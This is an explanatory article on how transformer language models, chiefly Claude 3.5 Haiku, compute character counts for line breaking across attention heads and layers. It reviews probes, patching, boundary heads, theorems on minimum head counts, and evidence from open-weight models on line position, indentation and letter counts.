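# How large language models spread counting across attention heads and layers

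## Counting inside a transformer and the tests used to study it

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token. A token is a chunk of text, often a short word but sometimes a word fragment or punctuation mark, and the model receives it as an integer from a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all current models are transformers, neural networks that process the tokens of a text in parallel through a stack of layers. The integers do not encode how many characters each token has or how many characters have appeared since the last line break. Yet models perform many tasks that depend on such quantities, with varying success, including ending lines at the right width, counting the items in a list and stopping near a requested number of words. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, have looked for where these counts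 come from, and they understand the case of line breaks best.

### The line-breaking task

Source code, email archives, court rulings and scanned articles often have a fixed line width, with a newline before any word that would run past the limit. A model that learns to predict such text has to predict those newlines too. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, does this. Anthropic first put the work online in October 2025.

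The running example is a short passage about engineers choosing a chemical element, with a limit of 50 characters per line. Its last, unfinished line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That line has 42 characters, and adding a space and "aluminum" (element 13) would bring it to 51, so the correct prediction is a newline. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the element is tin, which would bring the line to only 46 characters, so the correct prediction is "tin".

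In the example, the character count is 42. This is the number of characters since the last newline, including those of the current token. The line width, the length at which the document wraps its lines, is 50. The number of characters remaining is the width minus the count, or 8, which is enough for " tin" but one too few for " aluminum".

The prompt doesn't give the line width, so the model has to infer it from earlier lines. Each newline provides a lower and an upper bound, because the last word before it fit and the next word did not. The first line of the passage is 49 characters long, and adding the next word, "the", would have made it 53. That line is therefore consistent with any limit from 49 to 52, and a limit of 51 would have left room for "aluminum". Gurnee and colleagues leave open how close the model comes to ideal inference from such bounds, and work with the rougher idea that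 it uses the lengths of the preceding lines.

The team began with probes and patching (both explained below) but made little progress because they were looking for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a blend of current position and line width. They got further with an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features strengthen or weaken others on a given prompt. In the graph for the aluminum prompt, features for token lengths feed into features for the character count and the line width. These combine into an estimate of the characters remaining, which then combines with features for the planned next word to raise or lower the probability of a newline.

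Gurnee and colleagues removed the newlines from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at every width.

### The residual stream and attention heads

For each token, a transformer maintains a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector starts as an encoding of the token itself, called the embedding, and changes from layer to layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and treats it as the channel through which all parts of the model pass information to one another.

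A layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. Neither replaces the vector. Each computes an output and adds it. If x is a token's vector before the layer, h₁ to hₙ are the outputs of the heads at that token, and m is the output of the MLP, then the vector after the layer is

x′ = x + h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ + m

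The heads in a layer all work from x in parallel, so no head has access to what the others are adding. The MLP works from x plus the heads' outputs. Applying the equation layer after layer shows that the vector at any depth equals the embedding plus everything that earlier heads and MLPs have added, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

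Why this matters for counting is easiest to see in a toy case. Suppose a single direction u in the residual stream encoded the character count, so that the dot product u·x gave the number. Then

u·x′ = u·x + u·h₁ + … + u·hₙ + u·m

One head might contribute 20, another 15 and another 7, and the next layer would find 42, with no record of which head supplied which part. A single head could also contribute the whole 42. The architecture permits either arrangement, and the total looks the same in both. (Components also rescale the vector before they use it, a step that the equation leaves out. For a given vector the rescaling multiplies all contributions by a common factor, so their proportions survive.)

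What a single head adds depends on two separable parts. Its QK part, short for query and key, compares the current token's vector with those of the tokens available to it, normally the current token and everything before it, and turns the scores into attention weights that sum to one. Its OV part, for output and value, determines what the head extracts from each of those tokens and which vector it writes as a result. At token i the head's output is

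Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W xⱼ

where the weights A come from the QK part and the matrix W from the OV part. QK sets where the head looks, OV what it writes.

Because attention weights sum to one, a head outputs a weighted average rather than a total. A head that attends evenly to ten identical vectors produces the same output as it would for twenty. So a head cannot count just by attending evenly to everything. The early heads in Haiku avoid this problem by using the previous newline as a fixed reference point.

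### Probes, principal components, ablation and patching

A probe is a simple regression or classifier that researchers train to predict a known quantity from a model's internal vectors. Gurnee and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts the character count from Haiku's residual stream after layer 1 (the second layer, since numbering starts at 0). The regression explained 98.5% of the variance in the count (R² = 0.985). They also trained a classifier to choose a count from 1 to 150, and its root mean squared error was 5 characters. That error is large for the aluminum prompt, where the decision depends on one character, although both probes use vectors from an early stage of the computation.

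Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The team averaged the residual stream after layer 2 for each of 150 character counts. Six directions captured 95% of the variance among these averages, and they span the count subspace. Within this subspace, the averages lie along a twisting curve, the count manifold, and move along it as the count rises. The regression alone would not have revealed the curve, because a straight line also fits very well to a coil that advances steadily in one direction. A high R² is therefore no evidence that the model stores the count along a straight line.

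In ablation, researchers replace part of a model's activity with zeros, an average or values from another run, and measure what changes. When Gurnee and colleagues zeroed the count subspace in a single early layer, the model's prediction error rose substantially only where the next token was a newline. They compared this with removing a random subspace of the same size.

Activation patching copies internal activations from one run of a model into another. For example, a researcher can copy the count activations from a 42-character line into a 20-character line and check whether the model now breaks the shorter line early. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that the direction of copying affects the conclusion. Copying from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether the activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while the reverse tests whether they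 are necessary for it.

Gurnee and colleagues edited the model's activations on the aluminum prompt using a method similar to patching, but with averages instead of activations from a second run. At the final token, they subtracted the mean vector for a count of 42 and added the mean vector for another count. They made a matching change at the previous token to keep the two positions consistent, and repeated the edit in three adjacent early layers. The prediction of a newline changed with the substituted count, even though the text stayed the same. Restricting the edit to the six-dimensional subspace was enough to produce this effect.

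Experiments like these often try to identify a circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out some task. Researchers disagree about how much a circuit must reproduce to count as an explanation, but some of the tests support much stronger claims than others.

### Decodable, written and causally used

A count is decodable if a probe can recover it from the activations, but this does not show that the model uses the count. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes reliably recovered linguistic properties from models that could not use those properties for their task. With more flexible probes, there is also a risk that the probe itself computes the property from other information. In a list that repeats one word, the number of repetitions and the position of the last token rise together, so unless the experimenter varies them separately, a probe for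 position will look like a probe for the count.

A probe can often decode the correct count of a list from a model's activations even when the model answers incorrectly. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), last-layer probes recovered the true count about 92 to 98% of the time across seven models, while the models answered correctly only about 30 to 89% of the time. On the prompts the models got wrong, the probes were still 85 to 96% accurate, compared with about 7% for a baseline probe with shuffled labels.

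Two papers accept the probe's result and place the failure later in the network, but they explain it differently. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) traces the failure in five small models to an MLP block at roughly 85 to 93% of the network's depth. The block overwrites the count with a fixed wrong answer, and ablating it changes that answer. In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) finds that the directions that encode the count are nearly perpendicular to those the output layer uses to compute scores for digits. Retraining only the digit rows of that layer brought accuracy to between 60.7 and 100% across four tasks when the next token had to be a digit, but left free text generation at 0%, so this mismatch can't fully explain the failure.

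A component writes towards a count if part of its output lies along the directions that encode the count. Researchers measure each head's direct contribution by projecting its output onto those directions. This requires no intervention, and because the residual stream is a sum, they can compare the contributions of all the heads on one scale. The measurement does not capture what happens afterwards. A later component may ignore the contribution or cancel it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons remove information written by earlier layers.

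A count is causally used if changing it changes the model's behaviour. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), a study of six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, gives the clearest example of a count that can be decoded where it is not causally used. A linear readout recovered the running count at every depth the researchers probed, but shifting the count changed the answer only at mid-depth. Probing alone would not have singled out the middle layers. It is less safe to conclude that a count is unused because behaviour survives its removal, since the behaviour may depend on a second copy of the information, as Barez and colleagues point out.

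For Haiku, the main interventions act on the whole count subspace, and they provide good evidence that the model uses the information in it. The evidence about which heads write to that subspace, and how much each one adds, comes largely from measuring their direct contributions.

### One counter or many parts

Some earlier networks seemed to have an identifiable counter. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) trained recurrent networks on *War and Peace* and Linux source code, character by character. These included LSTMs, which carry memory cells forward from each character to the next. One cell started at a high value on each line and decayed with every character until the newline. They identified this cell by watching its activity, so the result belongs with the decodable findings.

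A year later Shi, Knight and Yuret (2016), in *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length*, found both arrangements in one study. Their toy network, with four LSTM units, learned to copy strings of a's and b's. One unit fell by about 1 for each letter read and rose by about 1 for each letter written, and the output ended when it reached zero. Because the steps were not exactly 1, small errors added up on strings longer than any in training. When given 28 b's, the network wrote 27. In a full-scale English–French translator with 1,000 units per layer, no single unit tracked length that well. The best unit in the second layer had an R² of 0.894, a well-chosen set of seven reached 0.955, and all 1,000 together reached 0.981. These correlations are consistent with either one main counting unit supported by others or a count shared unequally among many units.

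A transformer must build the count at each token from the information its attention heads bring in, within a fixed number of layers, because it has no memory cell to increment with each character. It adds the heads' outputs together, so the count could be computed in one place or assembled from many parts.

If a single head did all the counting, researchers could identify it and fairly test that explanation by removing it. But when a dozen heads each contribute part of the count, removing one may change very little even though the model uses them all. A search for the few most important components may also return a list that looks complete but omits some of these heads. An explanation of how the model counts has to account for the omitted heads too.

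## Why several heads may be needed instead of one

Gurnee and colleagues found that several heads in Haiku's first two layers each supply part of the character count. These counting heads keep attending to the previous newline for different numbers of tokens, and the sum of their outputs gives the count. That is a finding about one trained model, and it leaves open whether a single head could have done the work. The team argues that it could not. They call the spread necessary, on the grounds that no individual component can vary its output enough to produce the whole count manifold. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

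1. The model has to tell about 150 counts apart using vectors of limited length, and only a curved representation leaves enough room between them.
2. A head's output is a weighted average of the vectors it attends to, after a linear transformation.
3. Those vectors have little of the curvature that the count needs.
4. MLPs contribute little to the count at this stage.
5. So several heads must each supply a piece of the curve.

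The argument for several heads is fairly strong for Haiku but weaker for transformers in general. It is about how precisely the model represents the count. Linear probes already recover an approximate count, but a line break can depend on a single character.

### Fitting 150 counts into a few dimensions

Suppose the model stored the counts along a ray, each one a step of δ beyond the last. To tell 41 from 42 reliably, δ would have to exceed the noise in the vectors, and the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. But a transformer's components rescale vectors to a common length before using them, which leaves only their direction. The directions of points on a straight line span at most half a turn, so 150 counts would be at most about 1.2 degrees apart on average.

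At the other extreme, 150 perpendicular directions would keep all the counts apart but use 150 dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues add that this would not be robust to noise in the estimate. With perpendicular vectors, 42 is as far from 43 as it is from 140, so a small error is as far from the correct vector as a large one. A curve that winds through six dimensions is a compromise. Its vectors can all have similar lengths, and the winding leaves more room between neighbouring counts.

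The team gives no figure for the noise the model must tolerate, so the argument supports a curve but does not establish how many dimensions it should have. Smaller ranges give the argument some support. Haiku represents the number of characters remaining, which the team studied up to 39, mostly in two dimensions.

### Ringing

Packing many counts into few dimensions causes ringing, a term from signal processing for the oscillations that follow a sharp peak. As the gap between two counts grows, the similarity between their vectors falls below zero and then rises above it again. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in the average activations, in the probes and in the features they extracted from the model.

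Ideally, each count would be similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. Six dimensions have room for only six mutually perpendicular directions, so 150 counts can't meet that condition. The best approximation keeps the broad components of the ideal pattern and drops the fine ones. The team illustrated this with points around a circle, compressed into five dimensions. If the five components have equal weight, the similarity of two points separated by an angle Δ is

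(1 + 2 cos Δ + 2 cos 2Δ) / 5

This equals 1 for identical points, falls to zero at 72 degrees and to −0.25 at about 104 degrees, then rises to 0.2 on the opposite side of the circle. The rise comes entirely from the missing fine components.

A simulation gave the same result without any such formula. The team placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve with ringing. In Haiku itself, the ringing grows as the similarity peaks sharpen from layer 0 to layer 3, as this account predicts. These results are good evidence that the model packs the count into few dimensions, but they don't show how many heads do this.

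### Comparing the count with the line width

Haiku represents the line width only on newline tokens and the character count on the current token. An attention head can compare them by taking the dot product of a query from the current token and a key from the newline. If each quantity were a single number, the score would be their product multiplied by a constant. A count of 48 and a width of 50 have a product of 2,400, and so do a count of 30 and a width of 80. These two lines would get the same score, although the first has 2 characters left and the second has 50. At any fixed width, the score would rise with the count, with no peak where the two match.

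Representing the count and the width as points on a circle avoids this problem. The dot product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is highest when they coincide. If the head rotates one of them by a fixed angle, the dot product is instead highest when the count and width differ by a fixed amount. The head can then detect that a line is about to end, whatever the line's width.

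This works only for curves that a linear map can slide along themselves. For a curve built from sines and cosines, that map rotates each sine-cosine pair by its own angle. Gurnee and colleagues found that sine and cosine components explain at most 10% less of the variance in Haiku's count manifold than the same number of principal components.

They also found heads that carry out the rotation, which they call boundary heads. In the residual stream, the probe directions for a count and a width are most similar when the two numbers are equal, but their cosine similarity reaches only about 0.25. After a boundary head's QK matrices transform the directions, the maximum similarity rises to nearly 1, and each count best matches a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer shows almost no pattern. Ringing still produces weaker matches at wrong distances, but the softmax, which turns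 scores into attention weights, favours the highest scores strongly enough to suppress these weaker matches.

The objection to a straight-line code applies to attention scores, but if both numbers are already at the same token, a linear readout can subtract one from the other without any curve. Haiku seems to do something close to this at about 90% of its depth, where the characters remaining and the length of the next token occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces with only moderate curvature. A flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't, and on real text it predicts newlines with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

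A transformer could also use plain numbers throughout. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) constructs one that stores each count divided by the length of the text so far and compares counts in a feed-forward layer (MLP). So a transformer can compare counts without a curve, though a curve is useful for comparing them through attention.

### What one boundary head confuses

The boundary heads show most clearly why several heads may be needed. As a line gets longer, the attention that one of these heads gives to the newline rises to a peak at a particular distance from the end and then falls. The head's output moves out and back along a nearly straight path, so two distances can produce the same output. One boundary head produces much the same output with 5 characters remaining as with 17, although a 10-character word fits only when 17 remain.

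Other boundary heads in the same layer rotate the count by different offsets, so their outputs change fastest at other distances. Gurnee and colleagues describe three. The first varies most between 0 and 10 characters remaining and again between 15 and 20, the second between 10 and 20, and the third between 5 and 15. The sum of the three outputs is an evenly spaced curve that separates all these distances. Two principal components capture 92% of the variance in the representation of characters remaining, so the curve lies close to a plane.

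The team repeated their ablation and substitution experiments on this plane and got results like those for the count subspace, so the model uses the combined signal. Because both interventions acted on the whole plane, they don't show what would happen with only one or two of the heads. In principle, two heads that write in different directions could already be enough to distinguish 5 from 17, with the third improving the spacing.

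The team reports that they found one boundary head first and correctly predicted that there had to be others to provide the curvature. This supports the theory, although it is a fairly weak prediction for a model with many heads. The heads' differing offsets are stronger evidence, because simple duplicates would not need them. But boundary heads also recur at several layers, usually in sets of about three with similar relative offsets. The need for curvature can explain why each set has several heads, but not why the model has several sets. Later sets might refine the estimate or duplicate it.

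### How far one head can bend

The claim that a head is limited by the curvature of its inputs needs some qualification. Attention weights can change with position in complicated, non-linear ways, so the head's output may not have to follow a straight path. It does have to stay inside the convex hull of the transformed inputs, the smallest convex shape that contains them all.

Take a head that divides its attention between a newline, which contributes the vector n, and ordinary tokens, which all contribute the vector t. Its output is

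a n + (1 − a) t

where a is the attention on the newline. This is always a point on the straight segment between n and t. Non-linear weights can make the output speed up, slow down or turn back along the segment, but can't make it leave. With three vectors that do not lie on a line, the hull is a triangle and the output can trace a curve inside it. With seven vectors in general position, the hull has six dimensions. If the attention weights could vary freely, one head could then trace a small copy of the entire count manifold. Averaging alone therefore doesn't rule out a curve. The limits are how varied the inputs are and how freely the weights can move among them.

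*LimiX-2M* (2026), a paper on models for tabular data, works out one version of the first limit. If the vectors a head averages differ along only two directions, the head's output stays in the same plane, however it distributes its attention. Different heads can transform those two directions differently, so H heads together can reach up to 2H dimensions.

The inputs to Haiku's first layer have some curvature, but it represents the length of a single token, not its position in the line. Token embeddings encode lengths from 1 to 14 characters on a roughly circular curve with an extra ripple. The outputs of the most important heads in layer 0 look nearly like straight rays, although they add up to a curve. In layer 1, where the heads can draw on that curve, their outputs are curved too. The argument predicts this difference. The plots show average outputs over many prompts in the first three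 principal components, so they could miss smaller bends.

Gurnee and colleagues also describe a toy counter with only one head. The head gives each token since the newline a small, fixed share of attention, α, and leaves the rest on the newline. The newline contributes a zero vector, while each token contributes a vector in a common direction u whose length is the token's number of characters. The output is then α × (character count) × u, which gives an exact count for lines of up to 1/α tokens. One head can therefore count characters in this idealised setting, but it puts the counts on a ray, which makes it harder to tell nearby counts apart.

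### Theorems on the minimum number of heads

Recent mathematical work gives exact limits for a much simpler model. Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, considered one attention layer without an MLP. The input is a string of n zeros and ones, and a linear readout at a fixed final token has to answer a yes-or-no question. For any question that depends only on the number of ones, they proved that the minimum number of heads equals the number of times the answer changes as that number rises from 0 to n. (GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, produced the proofs, and the proof checker Lean verified them.)

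| Question about the number of ones | Changes in the answer | Heads needed |
|---|---|---|
| Is it at least 42? | 1 | 1 |
| Is it between 40 and 45? | 2 | 2 |
| Is it odd? | n | n |

In the simplest case, a head treats all positions alike. If c is the number of ones, the head's contribution to the answer is a fraction (p + qc) / (r + sc), whose denominator is always positive. As c grows, this fraction either always rises or always falls, so a single cutoff cannot pick out a middle range of counts. The theorem also covers heads that use position.

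This agrees with the argument about curvature, since a straight line is bad at picking out a band. A boundary head can respond to a band on its own only because the theorem's assumption of a fixed query doesn't hold for it. Its query already contains the curved count that earlier heads built.

The theorem gives much less support to the need for as many as 11 heads, the number that Gurnee and colleagues used for their fullest estimate of the count from the first two layers. In the idealised model, two heads are enough to single out any count. Suppose one head writes 1/(c + 1) and the other writes 1/(c + 2), in separate directions. A linear readout can then compute

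1 + 1849/(c + 1) − 1936/(c + 2) = (c − 42)² / ((c + 1)(c + 2))

which is zero when c is 42 and positive for every other count. Different readout weights would single out a different count from the same two heads. At c = 43, however, the result is only about 0.0005, while the readout multiplies the heads' outputs by nearly 2,000. An error of one millionth in either output would be enough to hide the difference. The case for more than two heads depends on noise, which the theorem leaves out.

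One larger head cannot always replace several. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) proved in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* that k heads can determine whether a string of k bits has an odd number of ones, but cannot do this for k + 1 bits. This limit holds even with unlimited vector dimension and numerical precision. When they multiplied out the denominators, every term was a product of k factors, each depending on at most one bit. Each term therefore omits at least one of the k + 1 bits, but the answer depends on all of them. The proof is for a single layer with a linear readout, while Haiku has many layers, each with an MLP.

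### Letting an MLP supply the curve

A single counting head followed by a suitable MLP could in principle produce the manifold, because the MLP can apply a non-linear function to a count on a ray and write a curve back to the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues allow for this by saying that several heads are needed when MLPs don't contribute. For Haiku, they report that attention outputs affect the count representation four times as much as MLPs do, and they leave MLPs out of the rest of the counting analysis. That simplification is reasonable, but the MLPs' smaller contribution could still supply some of the curvature.

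A known lower bound allows a more complex readout to substitute for additional heads. *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* (2026) considers h heads followed by a rational function, a ratio of polynomials, of degree p. To determine whether the number of ones among n bits is odd, the product hp must be at least n/4. For 100 bits, a linear readout (p = 1) therefore needs at least 25 heads. With a readout of degree 25, the bound allows a single head but doesn't prove that one head is enough.

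One head is enough for another counting task. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) studies counting how many times the last token of a sequence appears in it. In one of the paper's constructions, a single head gives each of the c copies of that token a weight of 1/c, and an MLP converts 1/c into c. The construction needs a marker for the last position because averaging alone cannot distinguish the sequences 10 and 1100, which have the same proportion of 1s. This example comes from *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024).

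With one head, the MLP in this construction must separate values as close as 1/42 and 1/43, which differ by about 0.00055. Yehudai and colleagues proved that doing so requires the MLP's width to grow in proportion to the length of the sequence. They also give a one-head construction whose MLP need not grow with the sequence, but it requires at least as many embedding dimensions as there are words in the vocabulary. In small transformers that they trained from scratch, adding layers and heads reduced counting errors, although the task does not strictly require extra heads. Every configuration got worse as the vocabulary grew.

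### Other reasons to have many heads

Besides curvature, limited capacity could also explain why counting is spread across heads. In *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, Adler (2025) studied how many relations between tokens the QK part of a layer can store when the total key dimension (the number of heads multiplied by the width of each head's keys) is fixed. When the embeddings had to share a limited number of dimensions, several narrow heads stored more relations than one wide head because the relations interfered less. This held even when every token had only one correct target, and also in a single-layer transformer with GPT-2 embeddings.

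In a model of fixed size, however, adding heads makes each one narrower. *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (2020) shows that a head narrower than the length of the sequence cannot produce arbitrary outputs. BERT-Large, which has 1,024 dimensions, performed worse with more than eight heads, when each head had fewer than 128 dimensions. Haiku's count subspace has only six dimensions, so head width is unlikely to be the reason a single head cannot write the whole curve.

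Adler's result is about where heads attend, not the shape of their outputs, so we would expect many heads even for tasks that need no curve. The number of counting heads in Haiku is therefore weak evidence for the curvature argument. The heads' nearly straight individual outputs, which add up to a curve, are much better evidence.

It is unclear whether other models must use the same arrangement. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves that transformers can express counting conditions built from polynomial inequalities of any degree, but a proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training will produce them. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest using their theorem as a reference point for judging whether the architecture requires counting to be spread across heads or training just happened to reach that solution. A more direct test for line breaking would be to train models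 with many narrow heads per layer and otherwise similar models with one wide head per layer on fixed-width text, then compare how accurately they place newlines. If the single-head models did as well, the next step would be to check whether their MLPs were curving the representation of the count instead.

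## Evidence from open-weight models on line position and letter counts

Outside researchers cannot inspect Haiku's activations, so they have to use models with public weights to check whether other models count in the same way. They have established a fair amount about how these models represent counts, but much less about which heads supply the counts.

### Line position in five model families

The closest replication of the Haiku work is T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026). The firm's researchers took 1,000 web documents without newlines, wrapped them at 150 characters and checked whether each model predicted a newline at the end of each line. Tokenizers encode line breaks differently, so the team accepted any predicted token that contained a newline.

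Model family mattered more than size. GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) predicted 19.7% of the newlines, while Pythia-410m, about a quarter of the size, predicted 63.8%. The Gemma-2 models predicted 71.1 to 78.1%, and the Qwen3 models with at least 1.7 billion parameters predicted 60.7 to 67.8%. T-Tech suspects that training data explain the gap, which is plausible because Pythia's training data include a lot of source code and court opinions, which often have fixed line widths. But the GPT-2 and Pythia families also encode token positions differently, and the team did not train any models to separate these explanations.

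Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, trained a small transformer to predict line breaks in synthetic text with a fixed width. A one-dimensional curve for the character count emerged fairly abruptly during training, just as the model's line-break predictions became accurate. This links the curve to learning the task, though it doesn't explain why GPT-2 does so badly.

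T-Tech's accuracy score covers only the places where a newline belongs, so it does not penalise a model for predicting newlines in the middle of a line. The team also tested only one line width, 150 characters, which is much longer than the 70 or 80 common in email and code. A low score might therefore mean that a model has learned only the usual widths.

T-Tech also trained a linear probe at each layer of seven models to predict the number of characters since the last newline. If T-Tech reports newline accuracy only for a whole model family, the table shows the family's range.

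| Model | Newlines predicted | Highest probe R² | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | not given | 0.791 | 5 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9–75.1% (family) | 0.491 | 18 |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (family) | 0.363 | 6 |

No model peaked in its first two layers, whereas a linear probe can recover Haiku's count almost perfectly after the second. The open models may build up the count over more layers. But when every line is 150 characters wide, the character count and the number of characters remaining add up to 150, so a probe that recovers one also recovers the other. A peak at layer 11 or 18 could therefore come from a later calculation of the space left on the line. Rewrapping the text at many widths, as Gurnee and colleagues did for Haiku, would separate the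 two quantities.

The probe scores also predict behaviour poorly. Pythia-160m has a slightly higher R² than Pythia-410m but predicts far fewer newlines. Even the best probe is imprecise. If positions are spread evenly over 150 characters, its R² of 0.868 corresponds to a typical error of about 16 characters. Gemma-2-9B places more than three-quarters of its newlines correctly, which would be very hard with so rough an estimate, so it almost certainly has more precise information than the probe extracts.

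These results do not show how many heads do the counting, because the probes read the residual stream, where the heads' outputs are already summed. Because the weights are public, T-Tech could have measured each head's direct contribution, but it did not. It also did not intervene on the models to check whether they use the position information.

The team looked for individual features with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, one feature is most active around character 62, and in Gemma-2-9B another peaks near character 69. In each of the three models examined, the 20 features that vary most with position have peaks spread across almost the whole line. T-Tech takes this as evidence for a distributed set of position features instead of a single counter. That is a reasonable description of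 how the models represent position, but the result is compatible with any number of heads, because a single head whose output moves along a curve could activate all these features in turn.

### A period close to the length of the line

T-Tech also measured how many characters the curve takes to make a full turn. For each position in the line, the team averaged the model's activations and plotted the average on the first two principal components. They then fitted a straight line to the angle around the centre of the plot to calculate the period, which was 154.7 characters for Llama-3.1-8B, 154.2 for Qwen3-8B and 155.1 for Gemma-2-9B. (The report labels these figures as tokens, but it measures positions in characters.) The team notes that the period matches the length of the wrapped lines.

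The period probably reflects little more than the length of the line. Llama's angle changes by an average of 1.94 degrees per character, or about 289 degrees over the 149 steps across the line. The curve never completes a full turn, so the period is an extrapolation.

The same fit also returns a period of this size for curves that have no such cycle. Principal component analysis tends to turn any smooth, ordered series into an arch. A simple version, for position p on a 150-character line, is

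(cos(πp/150), cos(2πp/150))

The first coordinate completes half a wave along the line and the second a whole one, so the point traces an arch that never returns to its start. The angle around the centre changes by 270 degrees, more slowly near the ends. Fitting a straight line to this angle gives a period of about 170 characters with an R² of about 0.99, compared with 0.983 for Llama. The fit is even more misleading for GPT-2. Its angle moves in the main direction on only 57.7% of steps, not much more than chance, yet the fit still gives a period of 177 with an R² of 0.894.

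Smooth curves can also arise from the statistics of the training text. *Symmetries in language statistics shape the geometry of model representations* proves that word-embedding models arrange the months in a circle if the chance that two months appear together depends only on the time between them. A model might therefore place neighbouring positions close together without using the resulting curve for a rotation. A simple check would be to wrap the text at 300 characters and see whether the period changes. If the curve has a true cycle of 155 characters, it would go round almost twice, but if the period comes from the range of positions, the period should rise to around 300.

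### Brackets, indentation, tables and magnitudes

If curves like Haiku's are a general way to represent ordered quantities, they should appear outside line breaking too. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for them in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. For each value of a quantity, they averaged the activations of the relevant tokens. They then counted the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance among the averages.

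| Quantity | Values | Components needed | Best probe score on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0–10 | 1 | 53–57% |
| Table column | 0–8 | 1 | 98–99.6% |
| Python indentation | 0–5 levels | 2–3 | about 94% |
| Table row | 0–14 | 1–4 | 75–82% |
| Power of ten of a number | 0–8 | 4–5 | R² 0.54–0.69 |

Bassi and Tomar conclude that bracket depth and table column form one-dimensional curves but that numeric magnitude forms no coherent curve. The bracket result is weaker than the table suggests, and the result for table column is more convincing. In Gemma-2-2B, the averages for bracket depths 2 to 10 point in almost the same direction, and only depth 0 stands apart. One component could therefore explain most of the variance by separating text inside brackets from text outside, without counting the depth. The probes also reached at least 99% on their training data but only 53 to 57%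 on new data.

The paper suggests that a clean curve appears when the model can compute the quantity from the token itself, without combining information across positions. This doesn't fit the two cases it was meant to explain, bracket depth and table column, because both are running counts, as line position is. In "(((" the same token appears at depths 1, 2 and 3, and a cell's column number depends on how many separators come before it in the row.

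The three models differ most in how their heads transform these quantities. Bassi and Tomar measured the distances between the averages before and after applying a head's query matrix, part of the QK side of attention. Their twist score is 1 minus the correlation between the two sets of distances, so a higher score means the head rearranges the averages more. For indentation, the highest score was 0.803 in Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.214 and 0.331 in the Gemma models. For magnitude, it was 0.724, compared with 0.210 and 0.288. Bassi and Tomar describe Qwen's twisting as 4 to 10 times stronger, but these scores give a ratio of about 2.4 to 3.8. Qwen's indentation heads largely kept the values in order, while its magnitude heads scrambled them.

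These measurements are relevant to heads that compare counts, like Haiku's boundary heads, but they don't show which heads write the count or whether several heads write it together.

Bassi and Tomar also replaced the three main directions of each quantity with those from a token that had a different value. For table columns in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced probe accuracy from 94% to 11%, while replacing three random directions had almost no effect. The experiment locates the information the probe uses, but Bassi and Tomar acknowledge that it doesn't test whether the model uses that information. The Haiku experiments changed the model's predictions, and nobody has reported a comparable effect for these four tasks.

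### Counting letters in words

To count letters, a model has to know how its tokens are spelled, find the requested letter and then produce a digit. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) studied this task in base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The models completed prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is".

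On 10,000 prompts whose correct answers were split equally among 1, 2 and 3, the base models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma answered "1" most of the time, while Llama spread its answers almost evenly. Instruction-tuned models reached about 40%, and larger models did not do meaningfully better.

Yet linear probes often recovered the correct count. In the early layers of Qwen2.5-3B, their accuracy was above 90% for the number of letters within a single token. For the whole word, it was above 80% at the word's last token but fell below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer. Datta and colleagues kept the training and test words separate, so the probes could not simply memorise words. They argue that the models encode the count but fail to use it.

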